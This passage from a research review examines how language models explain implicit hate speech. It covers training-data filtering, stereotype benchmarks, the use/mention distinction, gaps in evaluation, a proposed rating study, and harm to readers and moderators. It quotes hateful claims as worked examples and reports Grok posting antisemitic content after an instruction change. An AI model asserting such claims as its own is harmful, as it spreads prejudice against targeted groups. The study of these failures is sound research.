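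People mostly use models that have had further training, and that training makes a large difference. Piot and Parapar (2024), in *Decoding Hate*, sent hateful messages to several chat models without giving them a task, then labelled the replies with a BERT-based detector. On one collection of messages, the detector classed 68.2% of Llama 2's replies as hateful, 59.3% of Mistral 7B's, 16.4% of GPT-3.5's and 4.9% of GPT-4's. Three annotators who read a sample of the replies found that the GPT models mostly argued against the hateful message.

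Instructions also made a large difference. Adding the standard "safe" prompt from Mistral's developers cut the model's share of hateful replies from 59.3% to 27.5%. Piot and Parapar got further reductions by telling Llama 2 and Mistral to counter hate speech or refuse to engage with it. These prompts changed the models' replies without changing what the models had absorbed in training. Although these models are now old, the result shows that the share of hateful replies is a poor measure of what a model has absorbed.

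Instructions can also lead a model to produce hateful text. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames are often behind hostility to white people. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model that was live for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. According to the company, the update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

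If xAI's account is right, the instructions explain when the posts appeared but not where their content came from, since an instruction to be blunt contains no theory about Jewish surnames. That theory could have come from Grok's training text or from the users' posts it was answering. Both were present, so we can't tell from the incident which was the source. Someone with access to the system could have tested this by giving Grok the same instructions and only neutral posts to answer. Any antisemitic theory in those replies would have had to come from training.

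Chatbots usually resist hateful conspiracy theories when a user states one openly. In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), researchers asked several chatbots questions based on conspiracy theories. When a question assumed that Muslims are replacing white people, the chatbots cited an unusually large number of reliable sources against the claim. They expressed particularly strong disapproval when a question assumed that Jewish elites want white people to die out. But they discussed theories about John F. Kennedy's assassination freely, sometimes without being asked.

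That pattern suggests that developers have trained their models to resist particular theories, and some chatbots resisted more strongly than others. This is reassuring when users ask open questions, but a model asked to explain a post that only hints at a theory has to state the theory.

### Stereotypes without a group's name

A model may avoid a stereotype when a group is named but still rely on it when the group is only hinted at. In an example from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question about "the Muslim" or about a man called Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day.

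The researchers tested 11 models with questions that each described two people and asked, for example, which of them had trouble remembering things. The text didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "unknown". One version of the text named the groups, while the other gave a cue instead, such as wrinkles for old age. The researchers started with 140 possible cues and kept the 60 that annotators reliably connected with a group.

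The bias score is:

bias = share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

"Questions answered" are those where the model picked a person instead of replying "unknown". Scores range from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (a stereotyped answer every time).

| Models | Correct "unknown" answers, group named | Correct "unknown" answers, group hinted at | Bias, group named | Bias, group hinted at |
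|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Vedula and colleagues emphasise that bias in the open models was six times higher when the text only hinted at the group than when it named the group. However, the averages imply that when these models picked a person, about 70% of their answers fitted the stereotype in both versions. They picked a person less often when the group was named. Naming the group seems to have prompted the models to decline, without changing the association that guided the answers they did give.

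Part of the difference may arise because the questions that name groups come from BBQ, an older public test that may have been in the models' training data.

The evidence is weakest for the groups that hate speech most often targets. Bias in the open models averaged 0.60 for caste and 0.43 for wealth and poverty, but 0.11 for religion. The researchers dropped race because annotators didn't agree on any of the cues for it.

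Apsel and Jones (2026) used a word association test in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The model receives a list of words, for example half about careers and half about family, and must attach a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is the share of career words that get a man's name, plus the share of family words that get a woman's name, minus 1. Random choices average 0 and a perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1.

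They covered 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including one about Islam and one about Judaism. They then compared models that answered at once with models that reasoned first:

| Models | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Claude, a score of 0.59 means about 79% of the words got the stereotyped name, and 0.18 means about 59%. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap.

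Reasoning didn't weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no significant change in any model. They suggest that reasoning lets some models apply the values they learned in safety training. On that view, the association remains, but the model has learned not to act on it when it reasons.

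These scores overstate how biased the models are in ordinary use. The researchers chose the 15 stereotypes because earlier models had shown consistent bias on them, and the test doesn't let the model decline to answer. Linking a woman's name to "family" is also much milder than writing a hateful claim. Even so, both studies show that models from 2025 and 2026 still have associations that a direct question wouldn't reveal.

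### What filtering does to detection

Removing hateful text before training could make a detector worse at recognising insinuations, because it needs some knowledge of the hateful beliefs behind them. Someone who had never come across the idea that white people build better places than others would see nothing wrong with the post about the best places to live. Levy and colleagues accept this point for conspiracy theories, and see no harm in a model learning about a theory, only in its presenting the theory as true.

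In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models to measure the effects of choices such as filtering toxic text from the training data. Most of their main experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored web pages with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen level of toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text. Stricter filtering reduced the amount of toxic text the models wrote but made them worse at recognising it. The models best at recognising toxic text were trained with the reverse filter, which removed the 8% of pages that Perspective scored as least toxic.

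They also removed whole sources from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The table shows the change relative to a model trained on every source. OpenWeb is a collection of web pages.

| Source removed | Share of the data | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.4% | +4.2% |

The losses in detection are small. On ToxiGen, the test closest to implicit hate speech, the score fell from 90.8 to 90.3 when either books or OpenWeb was removed from the pretraining data. But Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled posts before testing it, which may have made up for much of what it had missed in pretraining. A model that is prompted without fine-tuning might lose more.

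Levy and colleagues also propose adding accurate text about the topics of conspiracy theories. The Wikipedia result supports this only loosely, because the experiment didn't test conspiracy theories. It found that models trained without Wikipedia wrote more toxic text, even though Wikipedia is only about 2% of the Pile.

A filter like this may be counterproductive for implicit hate speech. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Perspective missed about three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements. A filter that relies on it would leave many insinuations in the training data while removing open abuse, some of which could help a model understand what the insinuations mean.

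Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of text from C4 plus different amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme posts. As the 4chan share rose from zero to 25%, the models got steadily better at detecting toxic ToxiGen statements. The uncorrected models also wrote more toxic text as the share rose, at least up to 20%.

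The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts those numbers away from the toxic side while the model writes. The table gives the average toxicity of what the models wrote after ToxiGen prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
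|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After every correction, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained without it. Li and colleagues argue that the 4chan data gave the model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress without affecting anything else. Simple classifiers using the model's internal numbers were slightly better at separating toxic from harmless text when its training had included 4chan.

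The 4chan model scored 2.6 with strong steering, which also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because it did little damage to either model. Results on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, were similar but less pronounced. With weak steering, toxicity was 20.1 for the 4chan model and 24.8 for the other model.

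Perspective API also measured the toxicity in this experiment. A corrected model might have stopped producing slurs but kept producing insinuations, and its score would still have fallen. The result therefore supports keeping some toxic text in training to help detection, but it doesn't show that correction removes implicit hate speech from the model's output. The models were also very small by current standards, and the best share of toxic text may differ for large ones.

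### From absorbed associations to hateful explanations

These findings could support an argument that models write hateful explanations because of what they absorbed in training. The argument needs five steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Measured? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data contains hateful and conspiracy text | Yes, in public collections | No separate count of implicit hate speech |
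| Models learn to produce such content from it | Yes, in small models whose data researchers varied | The tests cover toxicity in general, not particular beliefs |
| The associations survive safety training | Partly | The tests cover stereotypes, and results differ between models |
| A request to explain a post brings them out | Not in these studies | No explanation task |
| They are the cause of the hateful claim in the explanation | Not in these studies | Other causes not ruled out |

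The fourth step is plausible because an explanation prompt contains a hateful post, and base models often continue hateful text with more of it. But the prompt also includes an instruction to analyse the post, and instructions can change a model's replies a great deal. Reasoning before answering also weakened the associations in some models. An explanation might therefore reflect fewer absorbed associations than a simple continuation would.

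The last step is the hardest to establish because a hateful claim in an explanation can have several other sources. The most obvious is the task itself, since a correct explanation has to state what the post implies. Another is fine-tuning, since GPT-2 could have learned its claim that white people "have been driven out of the country", and its blunt style, from the posts and implied statements in Latent Hatred.

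The words of a hateful explanation can also come from the post itself. ToXCL generated the explanation "White men are rapists" for a tweet that sarcastically insinuated that Black men are the real offenders. A racist stereotype absorbed in training would have pushed the model towards accusing Black men, so the system more likely took the group and the crime from the tweet and missed the sarcasm.

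BART's sentence about immigrants taking over society is a better candidate, since the idea was in neither the tweet nor the annotator's statement. It also shows how a model can attribute to a writer something they may not have meant, by filling a gap in a vague post with the most familiar stereotype about the group. The same tendency could contribute to false positives on posts that merely name a group.

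Absorbed associations can also improve an explanation. A model must have learned from text that cotton fields are linked with slavery, or triple brackets with antisemitism, to explain a post that relies on those links. Checking whether the explanation reports the hateful belief or asserts it requires separate tests of the explanation's wording.

An experiment could test the last two steps. Li and colleagues' models differ only in how much 4chan text they were trained on, so researchers could fine-tune all of them on the same harmless explanation task, have them explain the same vague posts, and count the hateful claims that the posts don't support. If the models trained on more 4chan text added more of these claims, the difference would have to come from pretraining. The researchers could also replace the real groups in the posts with invented ones. A model can't have absorbed a stereotype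 about a group that doesn't exist, so any hateful claim about it would have to come from the post, the prompt or the fine-tuning.

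## Testing whether an explanation reports a hateful claim or asserts it

In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang and colleagues end by warning that hateful expressions in explanations could distress users. They add, citing Levy and colleagues' study of GPT-2, that models may learn "implicit hateful or conspiracy-based logic", which makes the output less accountable. They didn't measure either risk, and high ratings for informativeness and clarity don't rule them out, because a racist claim stated as fact can score well on both.

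The proposed remedy is a filter that removes hateful statements or turns them into harmless ones. The filter would need to separate explanations that report a hateful claim from those that assert it, because removing every hateful statement would also remove the correct explanations.

### Use and mention

Philosophers call this the difference between use and mention. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, illustrate it with bananas. Someone uses the word when writing that bananas have a peel, but mentions it when writing that "bananas" has seven letters or that Dan said "bananas". Similarly, a person can use a hateful sentence to make its claim, or mention the sentence to report or criticise it.

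An implicitly hateful post doesn't state its hateful claim outright, so putting the claim in quotation marks could mislead readers into thinking the poster wrote those words. Whether an explanation reports the claim or asserts it therefore depends mostly on the words around the claim.

The verb that introduces a claim can determine whether an explanation reports the claim or asserts it. "The post implies that immigrants are taking over" leaves open whether they are, while "The post points out that immigrants are taking over" presents it as true, even though both sentences attribute the claim to the post. Linguists call verbs like "point out" and "reveal" factive, because a writer who uses one accepts the claim that follows.

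### Four ways an explanation can fail

The table shows four failures, with invented explanations of the post about the best places to live.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| States the claim without attribution | Non-white people make places worse. |
| Endorses the claim | The post points out that non-white people make places worse. |
| Adds a new hateful claim | The post implies that non-white people are criminals. |
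| Accepts a false premise while criticising the tone | The post is cruel because it mocks non-white people for something they can't help. |

The implied-statement format always omits attribution, and how much harm this does depends on how the statement is displayed. Most readers will understand that the statement reports someone else's view if it appears under a heading such as "What this post implies", but it reads as the platform's opinion if it is copied into a notice without that heading.

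A heading can't repair an endorsement, because the explanation itself says that the claim is true.

An explanation can fail even when it attributes every hateful claim to the poster, because it may add a claim that the post doesn't make. The reader then sees a new insult, and the poster is wrongly blamed for it. If a detector has flagged a harmless post by mistake, any hateful claim that the explanation attributes to the poster is an added one.

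The last failure is the easiest to miss because the explanation is critical of the post. In the example, it criticizes the mockery but treats as true the claim that non-white people make places worse. A rater who checks only for disapproval of the post would pass it.

Levy and colleagues count only texts that affirm a conspiracy theory. This rule would catch the first two failures but would miss a false accusation attributed to a source.

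Some explanations in the Latent Hatred study show that these failures are hard to see when the aim is to match a human answer. The writer of one tweet wishes that a man with a gun had been present and tells white people that "they hate us". GPT-2 wrote "white people are hated", and the annotator wrote "non-whites hate whites". ElSherief and colleagues fairly class GPT-2's sentence as a paraphrase of the annotator's. But both sentences repeat the grievance that the writer uses to justify a threat, and neither mentions the threat. GPT-2's sentence would therefore score well on similarity to the annotator's despite both problems.

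### The tweet about illegal immigrants

The example that Huang and colleagues print contains a clearer failure. The tweet says that illegal immigrants are not Americans and that Democrats have no right to an opinion. It breaks off at "depo", presumably the start of "deport". The paper gives four explanations:

| Written by | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Illegal immigrants should get deported |
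| GPT-2, ordinary training | Immigrants are not citizens of the US |
| GPT-2, Chain of Explanation | Immigrants are not Americans |
| BART, Chain of Explanation | Immigrants are taking over society |

The annotator had to infer very little, since the tweet itself seems to call for deportation. All three models dropped the word "illegal", which adds to the tweet's meaning by extending a claim about some immigrants to all of them. BART also added a claim about a takeover.

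BLEU-1 doesn't measure the difference. One in five words of BART's sentence matches the annotator's statement, which gives it a score of 20. One in four words matches in GPT-2's "Immigrants are not Americans", but the penalty for being a word shorter than the statement lowers its score to about 19.5. Huang and colleagues describe their models' results on this tweet as comparable with the baseline.

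The prompt makes this worse because it ends with "It is hateful because:" and the model completes the sentence. Read literally, "It is hateful because immigrants are taking over society" presents the takeover as a fact and as the reason for the label. The annotator's statement would also read as a fact after that opening. Ending the prompt with "It is hateful because it implies that" would make the sentence report the claim instead of asserting it, though BART's claim would still be an addition.

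The idea of a takeover in BART's output could have come from the post, the fine-tuning labels or pretraining. The post is the least likely source because it doesn't mention immigrants gaining power, although its mention of Democrats may have prompted other political complaints. The labels are a more likely source, since Latent Hatred includes the statement that minorities want to take over the world. That statement was probably in the original test set, but Huang and colleagues trained on roughly 4,770 posts from the same collection, and the labels for those posts could easily include similar statements.

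Several tests could separate these sources, and Huang and colleagues report none of them. The simplest is to search the training labels for words such as "take over", "invade" and "replace". If there are matches, a researcher can delete those labels, fine-tune BART again, and measure the probability the new model gives to "taking over society" after "Immigrants are". Measuring the probability is better than checking whether the sentence reappears, because BART may still give the phrase a high probability while generating something else. The researcher should also train a version with the same number of randomly chosen labels deleted, to check whether any deletion of that size would have changed the result.

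If deleting the takeover labels sharply lowered the probability, but deleting random ones did not, this would show that fine-tuning contributed. If the probability hardly moved, pretraining would be the better explanation. BART was pretrained to fill gaps in text, so the researcher could also have the model without fine-tuning complete a sentence such as "Immigrants are ___ society" and compare the result with those for other groups. To test the post's influence, they could remove the line about Democrats and run the fine-tuned model again.

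BART may have learned to write short accusations during fine-tuning and picked up this particular one during pretraining. A single sentence can't show how often BART writes such accusations, so the researcher would need to repeat the tests on many vague posts about immigrants.

### Models that mistake a mention for a use

If a language model could reliably tell use from mention, it could check explanations for the first two failures. Gligorić and colleagues tested this ability on counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or false statements. One of their examples repeats the charge that Jews are born greedy but argues against it, saying that it comes from medieval stereotypes.

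The researchers paired hateful statements with replies written by experts, and asked models whether each text used the problematic language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies for uses (±8.6 points) and 4.4% of the hateful statements for mentions. GPT-3.5 erred more often on the hateful statements, mistaking 20.0% of them for mentions and 6.8% of the replies for uses.

The mistakes carry over into hate speech detection. When the researchers asked whether a text was hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20.0%. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly recognised as mentions. The first mistake may cause the second, and the improvement from better prompts supports this, but some replies may be hard to classify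 for other reasons.

The best prompt defined the distinction between using and mentioning hateful language, stated that mentioning it doesn't make a text hateful, and gave examples. It also asked GPT-4 to decide step by step whether the language was used or mentioned before choosing a label.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.9% | 80.0% |
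| Instruction about mentions | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Definition, instruction, examples and steps | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full prompt removed more than four fifths of the false flags and missed only slightly more hate speech, so teaching the distinction works, at least for counterspeech.

Errors also varied by target group. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people and 9.1% of those defending people of colour, but only 1.2% for women and 0.8% for migrants. An automatic check could therefore make a model's explanations look worse for some groups merely because the check makes more errors for those groups.

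Quotation marks didn't help. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained them and 7.2% of the others, but the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 flagged two of them. In the misinformation results, the rate was also higher for replies with quotation marks (25.0% against 9.8%), but there were again few of them. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote when the original language is severe, which would explain the difference even if the marks themselves don't make flagging more likely.

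Explanations may be harder to classify than counterspeech. In the misinformation test, models made fewer mistakes when a reply used strong words such as "fake" or "lies". A neutral explanation for a moderator usually contains no such words, because it only reports what the post implies.

GPT-4 is now old, and a newer test suggests that the basic distinction has become easier for language models. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. In one kind of pair, the first sentence calls a woman a slur and the second says that doing so is wrong. A frontier language model classified every sentence correctly. This result is a best case, because the model had helped write the test and knew its design, and the sentences came from 40 simple templates.

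Their scoring method is more useful than the perfect score. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. On the pairs with slurs, the best of their simple classifiers labelled 93% of sentences correctly but only 82% of pairs. Someone testing an automatic checker for explanations could score it the same way on pairs such as "The post implies that immigrants are taking over" and "The post points out that immigrants are taking over". The checker should flag only the second, because "points out" presents the claim as true. If it flags both, it is reacting to the topic.

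### What toxicity scores measure

Many studies check a model's output by running it through a toxicity classifier. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier on 180 replies to pro-Russian claims, some of them hateful, about the war in Ukraine. Language models wrote the replies and repeatedly revised the prompts to make the replies more persuasive. The researchers then compared these replies with ones written by trained staff of non-governmental organisations, taken from two collections, CONAN and MT-CONAN. All scores run from 0 to 1.

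| Replies | Toxicity | Insult | Threat | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, after refinement | 0.061 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.725 |
| Expert-written, CONAN | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.745 |
| Expert-written, MT-CONAN | 0.062 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.745 |

The generated replies score very low on toxicity, insult and threat, but high on offensiveness. The first three scores come from Detoxify, a model trained on labelled online comments. Offensiveness is the probability that a second classifier, trained on tweets, assigns to the label "offensive". An average of 0.725 is therefore the mean of these probabilities, not the share of replies that are offensive.

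The classifier was just as confident about the experts' replies. Kronfeld and colleagues think it reacts to the hateful or misleading claim that a reply has to restate, and they conclude that only the comparison between groups is informative. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The classifier could also be reacting to war, religion and other subjects that come up in such replies. Scoring the replies again without the restated claim would show which explanation is right.

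Neither score measures whether a text reports a claim or asserts it. "The post raises a fair concern about immigrants taking over society" is polite and would probably get a low toxicity score, although it endorses the claim. An accurate explanation that spells out a vicious insult may get a high score. A developer who chose between two explanation models by toxicity alone would tend to pick the vaguer or more polite one.

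Scores from reward models have a similar bias. A reward model predicts how much people would like a piece of text, and developers use it to train chatbots or grade their answers. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain 30,899 posts from SBIC. The models saw the post alone, the post with its label, or the post with its label and the annotators' notes on the target group and stereotype. General-purpose reward models gave lower scores to the explanations written with more information, which named the stereotype more often.

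People tended to prefer the better-informed explanations, though Vecchi and colleagues say this preference was noisy, so not every low score was a mistake. But a developer who trained an explanation model on these scores would teach it to leave out the claim, which is the part the reader needs.

The logical inference test that *Deconstructing Stereotypes* uses on counterspeech addresses the question more directly. A model takes the hateful post as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis, and estimates whether the reply follows from the post or contradicts it. A reply that follows from the post probably agrees with it, while a contradiction probably indicates a rebuttal.

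A good explanation says what the post means, so it shouldn't contradict the post. For explanations, the test therefore has to change direction, with the explanation as the premise and the hateful claim as the hypothesis. The claim that immigrants are taking over society follows from "The post points out that immigrants are taking over society" and from the bare sentence "Immigrants are taking over society", but not from "The post implies that immigrants are taking over society". This would test for the first two failures, but someone would still need to check that the inference model handles verbs such as "imply" and "point out" correctly.

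### What current evaluations leave out

No published study seems to have measured how often explanations of hate speech assert the claims they should only report, though several have come close.

The annotators who rated the Explain the Flag system could mark an explanation as irrelevant, vague, repetitive, incorrect, too long or "other". Liartis and colleagues gave them no label for an explanation that repeated or endorsed the hateful claim, so an annotator who noticed this had to choose "incorrect details" or "other", or write a comment. Readers therefore can't tell from the published ratings how often explanations repeated or endorsed the claim.

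*HateXScore* grades the reasoning in an explanation with a formula:

score = (states a conclusion + quotes words that matter + names the group + is consistent) / 4

The first and third parts are 0 or 1. The second is the change in the model's probability that the post is hateful when the quoted words are hidden. For a post that the model classifies as hateful, the last part is 1 if that change is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a protected group.

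Suppose an explanation calls a post hateful, names immigrants as the target, and quotes words that change the probability by 0.6. It scores (1 + 0.6 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.9. If the explanation then adds that immigrants really are taking over society, the score can stay at 0.9, because the formula doesn't measure whether the explanation endorses the claim. Three experts checked 600 GPT-4o explanations against the measure, but they judged the quotations, the target group and whether the post was hateful, so their agreement with the measure isn't evidence about endorsement.

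In the existing research, the consistency tests by Mothilal and colleagues come closest to measuring added claims. In one case, a model's output described its reasons for calling a post toxic as complete, but the model gave more reasons when the researchers asked what outside information was needed. One of these may have been an accusation of victim-blaming that its first answer hadn't relied on. That is a new accusation against the post's writer, not a new insult to a group. The method could still be useful, because a model that keeps finding reasons may also keep finding hidden meanings.

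### A test that researchers could run

People would have to judge the explanations, at least at first. The sample should contain implicitly hateful posts and harmless posts that the detector wrongly flagged. The harmless posts should include news reports and counterspeech, which may mention a hateful claim without asserting it. The researchers should generate the explanations with the prompt and settings that the platform will use.

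A reasonable start would be 200 explanations of hateful posts and 200 of harmless ones for each target group. If 10 of 200 explanations have a particular failure, the observed rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Samples of this size are large enough to distinguish a rate of 5% for one group from 12% for another, but not 5% from 8%. With six groups and three raters per explanation, the test requires 7,200 judgements. At a minute each, these would take 120 hours, which a platform can afford.

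Raters should see the explanation exactly as its reader would, including any heading, but not the name of the model. Some raters should belong to the target group. Before they see the explanation, they should write down what they think the post implies, if anything, so that the explanation can't sway their reading. They would then answer these questions:

1. Does the explanation correctly identify what the post implies, or correctly say that it implies nothing hateful?
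2. If it contains a hateful claim, is it clear whose claim that is?
3. Does any wording present the claim as true or reasonable?
4. Does it contain a hateful claim that the post neither states nor implies?
5. Does it accept something false that the post takes for granted, even while criticising the post?

Without the first question, a model could pass by always writing "This post is hateful towards a protected group", which avoids the four failures on hateful posts but explains nothing. Raters need the most training on the last question, because they have to identify the premise before they can say whether the explanation accepts it. A few worked examples would help, including some in which the explanation strongly condemns the post.

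The researchers should measure rater agreement separately for each question. Raters will probably agree more about attribution, which they can check in the wording, than about added claims, which depend on how they understand the post. Even trained native speakers often disagreed about implicit hate in the Persian dataset. If agreement on added claims is low, the researchers should read the disputed cases and report both the share of explanations that at least one rater marked and the share that a majority marked.

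Failures may be rare, and kappa can then be low even when raters agree on most explanations. Suppose two raters each mark 4% of the explanations as endorsements, but only half of the explanations marked by each rater are also marked by the other. They agree on 96% of the explanations, but kappa is only 0.48. The researchers should also report how many failures both raters marked. To check that the raters are paying attention, they can mix in pairs of explanations that differ only in a phrase, such as "implies" or "points out", and give credit only when a rater judges both correctly.

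The results should give separate rates for each type of failure, for each target group, and for hateful and harmless posts. A single average could mislead a platform. Suppose that 2% of the explanations of hateful posts contain an added claim, compared with 30% for harmless posts. The average of the two rates is 16%. But if the detector wrongly flags 20 harmless posts for every hateful one it catches, about 29% of the explanations people read will contain an added claim.

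The researchers could also use the human judgements to test an automatic checker, such as a language model with the full prompt from Gligorić and colleagues or the inference test with the explanation as premise. They should compare the checker's answers with the raters' for each failure and group, because a checker may do well on attribution and still miss a premise that the explanation accepts. A platform could then run the checker whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and have people review a sample of the explanations that passed.

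## What repeated hateful claims do to the people who read them

An explanation that states a hateful claim could distress readers, dull their reaction to hate speech, or make the claim seem more believable. Researchers have studied all three effects, but mostly with text written by people, such as online comments, news reports and political propaganda. Their results may not apply to a model's explanations, because these usually identify the claim as hateful.

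### Distress in the target group

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021 and combined the results wherever at least two measured the same thing. It reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives some of the results from experiments, which can show causation as well as correlation.

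| Effect of exposure on | Experiments | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 2 | 187 | 1.11 |
| Negative attitudes to the target group | 8 | 1,803 | 0.41 |
| Negative stereotypes | 9 | 1,932 | 0.28 |
| Trust between groups | 2 | 248 | −0.31 |
| Support for political violence | 2 | 373 | 0.08 |

The effect is large enough that the average person who had read hate speech would have more depressive symptoms than about 87% of those who hadn't. One of the two experiments studied Black Americans and the other gay and heterosexual men, so many participants belonged to the group that the hate speech attacked.

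The true effect in everyday life is probably much smaller. Small experiments often overestimate effects, and one of these two didn't assign people at random. Five surveys with 1,933 people found a much weaker link, with a d of 0.27. Experiments like these also measure how people feel soon after reading, not lasting depression. They do support the view that reading hate speech can lower a person's mood for a while.

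*Adolescents' Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (Tynes, McGee and English, 2025) followed 141 Black American adolescents for a week in December 2020. They reported about three experiences of online racism a day. The day after they encountered more racial discrimination online, they reported more anxiety and depressive symptoms, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier symptoms. Lasting differences between families can't explain the link because the method compares each adolescent with themselves, but a day of bad news could. The questions also covered direct attacks, such as doctored pictures of the participant, which are worse than reading an insult to one's group.

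Reading an explanation that repeats a hateful claim is more like witnessing racism than being attacked directly. Gibson, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying online racism*, measured witnessed racism separately, with questions about, for example, jokes aimed at Black people in general. They surveyed 135 Black adolescents in autumn 2020 and again a year later. Those whose exposure to witnessed racism had risen most tended to have more depressive symptoms in the second survey, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in symptoms. The second survey measured both exposure and symptoms, so adolescents who already felt low may have noticed or remembered more racism. Patel and Wang (2025), in *Online Racial Discrimination and College Student Mental Health*, describe earlier findings on witnessed racism as less consistent than those on direct attacks.

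An explanation repeats the insult in blunter words for members of the target group who understood the post, and those who missed the hint read the insult there for the first time. Gibson and colleagues interpret a rising score partly as a growing ability to recognise racism, although their questions can't separate better recognition from more exposure. If recognition is itself part of the burden, teaching young people what coded insults mean adds to that burden.

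None of these studies looked at people who had been told that their own post was hateful. The accusation might well upset a poster who meant no harm, but that is a different kind of distress from the kind caused by reading hateful claims.

### Distress in moderators

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. About 77% saw hate speech at work, and a third of the moderators had distress scores typical of clinical depression.

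The 29% of moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also scored 8.7 points higher on a scale of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering). These gaps are roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Spence and DeMarco describe a dose-response effect, in which more exposure goes with more harm. However, moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often, so only daily exposure went with clearly higher scores.

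The survey doesn't show that the content caused the distress. Moderators answered it only once, and they reported how often they saw content that they found distressing, so someone who was already struggling may have counted more of it. A third of the moderators also saw child sexual abuse material, and the survey can't isolate the effect of hate speech. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder, but one case can't show how common this is.

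A moderator has normally read the post before the explanation, so any extra harm must come from what the explanation makes explicit or adds. That harm may be small when the post is hateful, but false positives are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of a million posts, wrong flags outnumbered correct ones by about 20 to one. If every explanation spelled out a hateful claim, moderators would read about 22 times as many hateful texts as they would without explanations, and the model would have invented most of them.

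Milder wording may not prevent the harm to readers. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that softening hateful comments didn't improve participants' mood or reduce their fatigue.

### Whether readers get used to hate speech

The best-known evidence for habituation comes from Poland. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) report an experiment with 76 people. Those who went through "desensitization training" were afterwards less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets than a control group. Prejudice here meant social distance, or unwillingness to accept members of a minority in one's close environment, according to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from the International Society for Research on Aggression.

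The researchers also surveyed 1,007 adults and 682 adolescents. People who often saw hate speech tended to be less sensitive to it, and less sensitive people tended to be more prejudiced. The surveys can't show which came first, because prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common.

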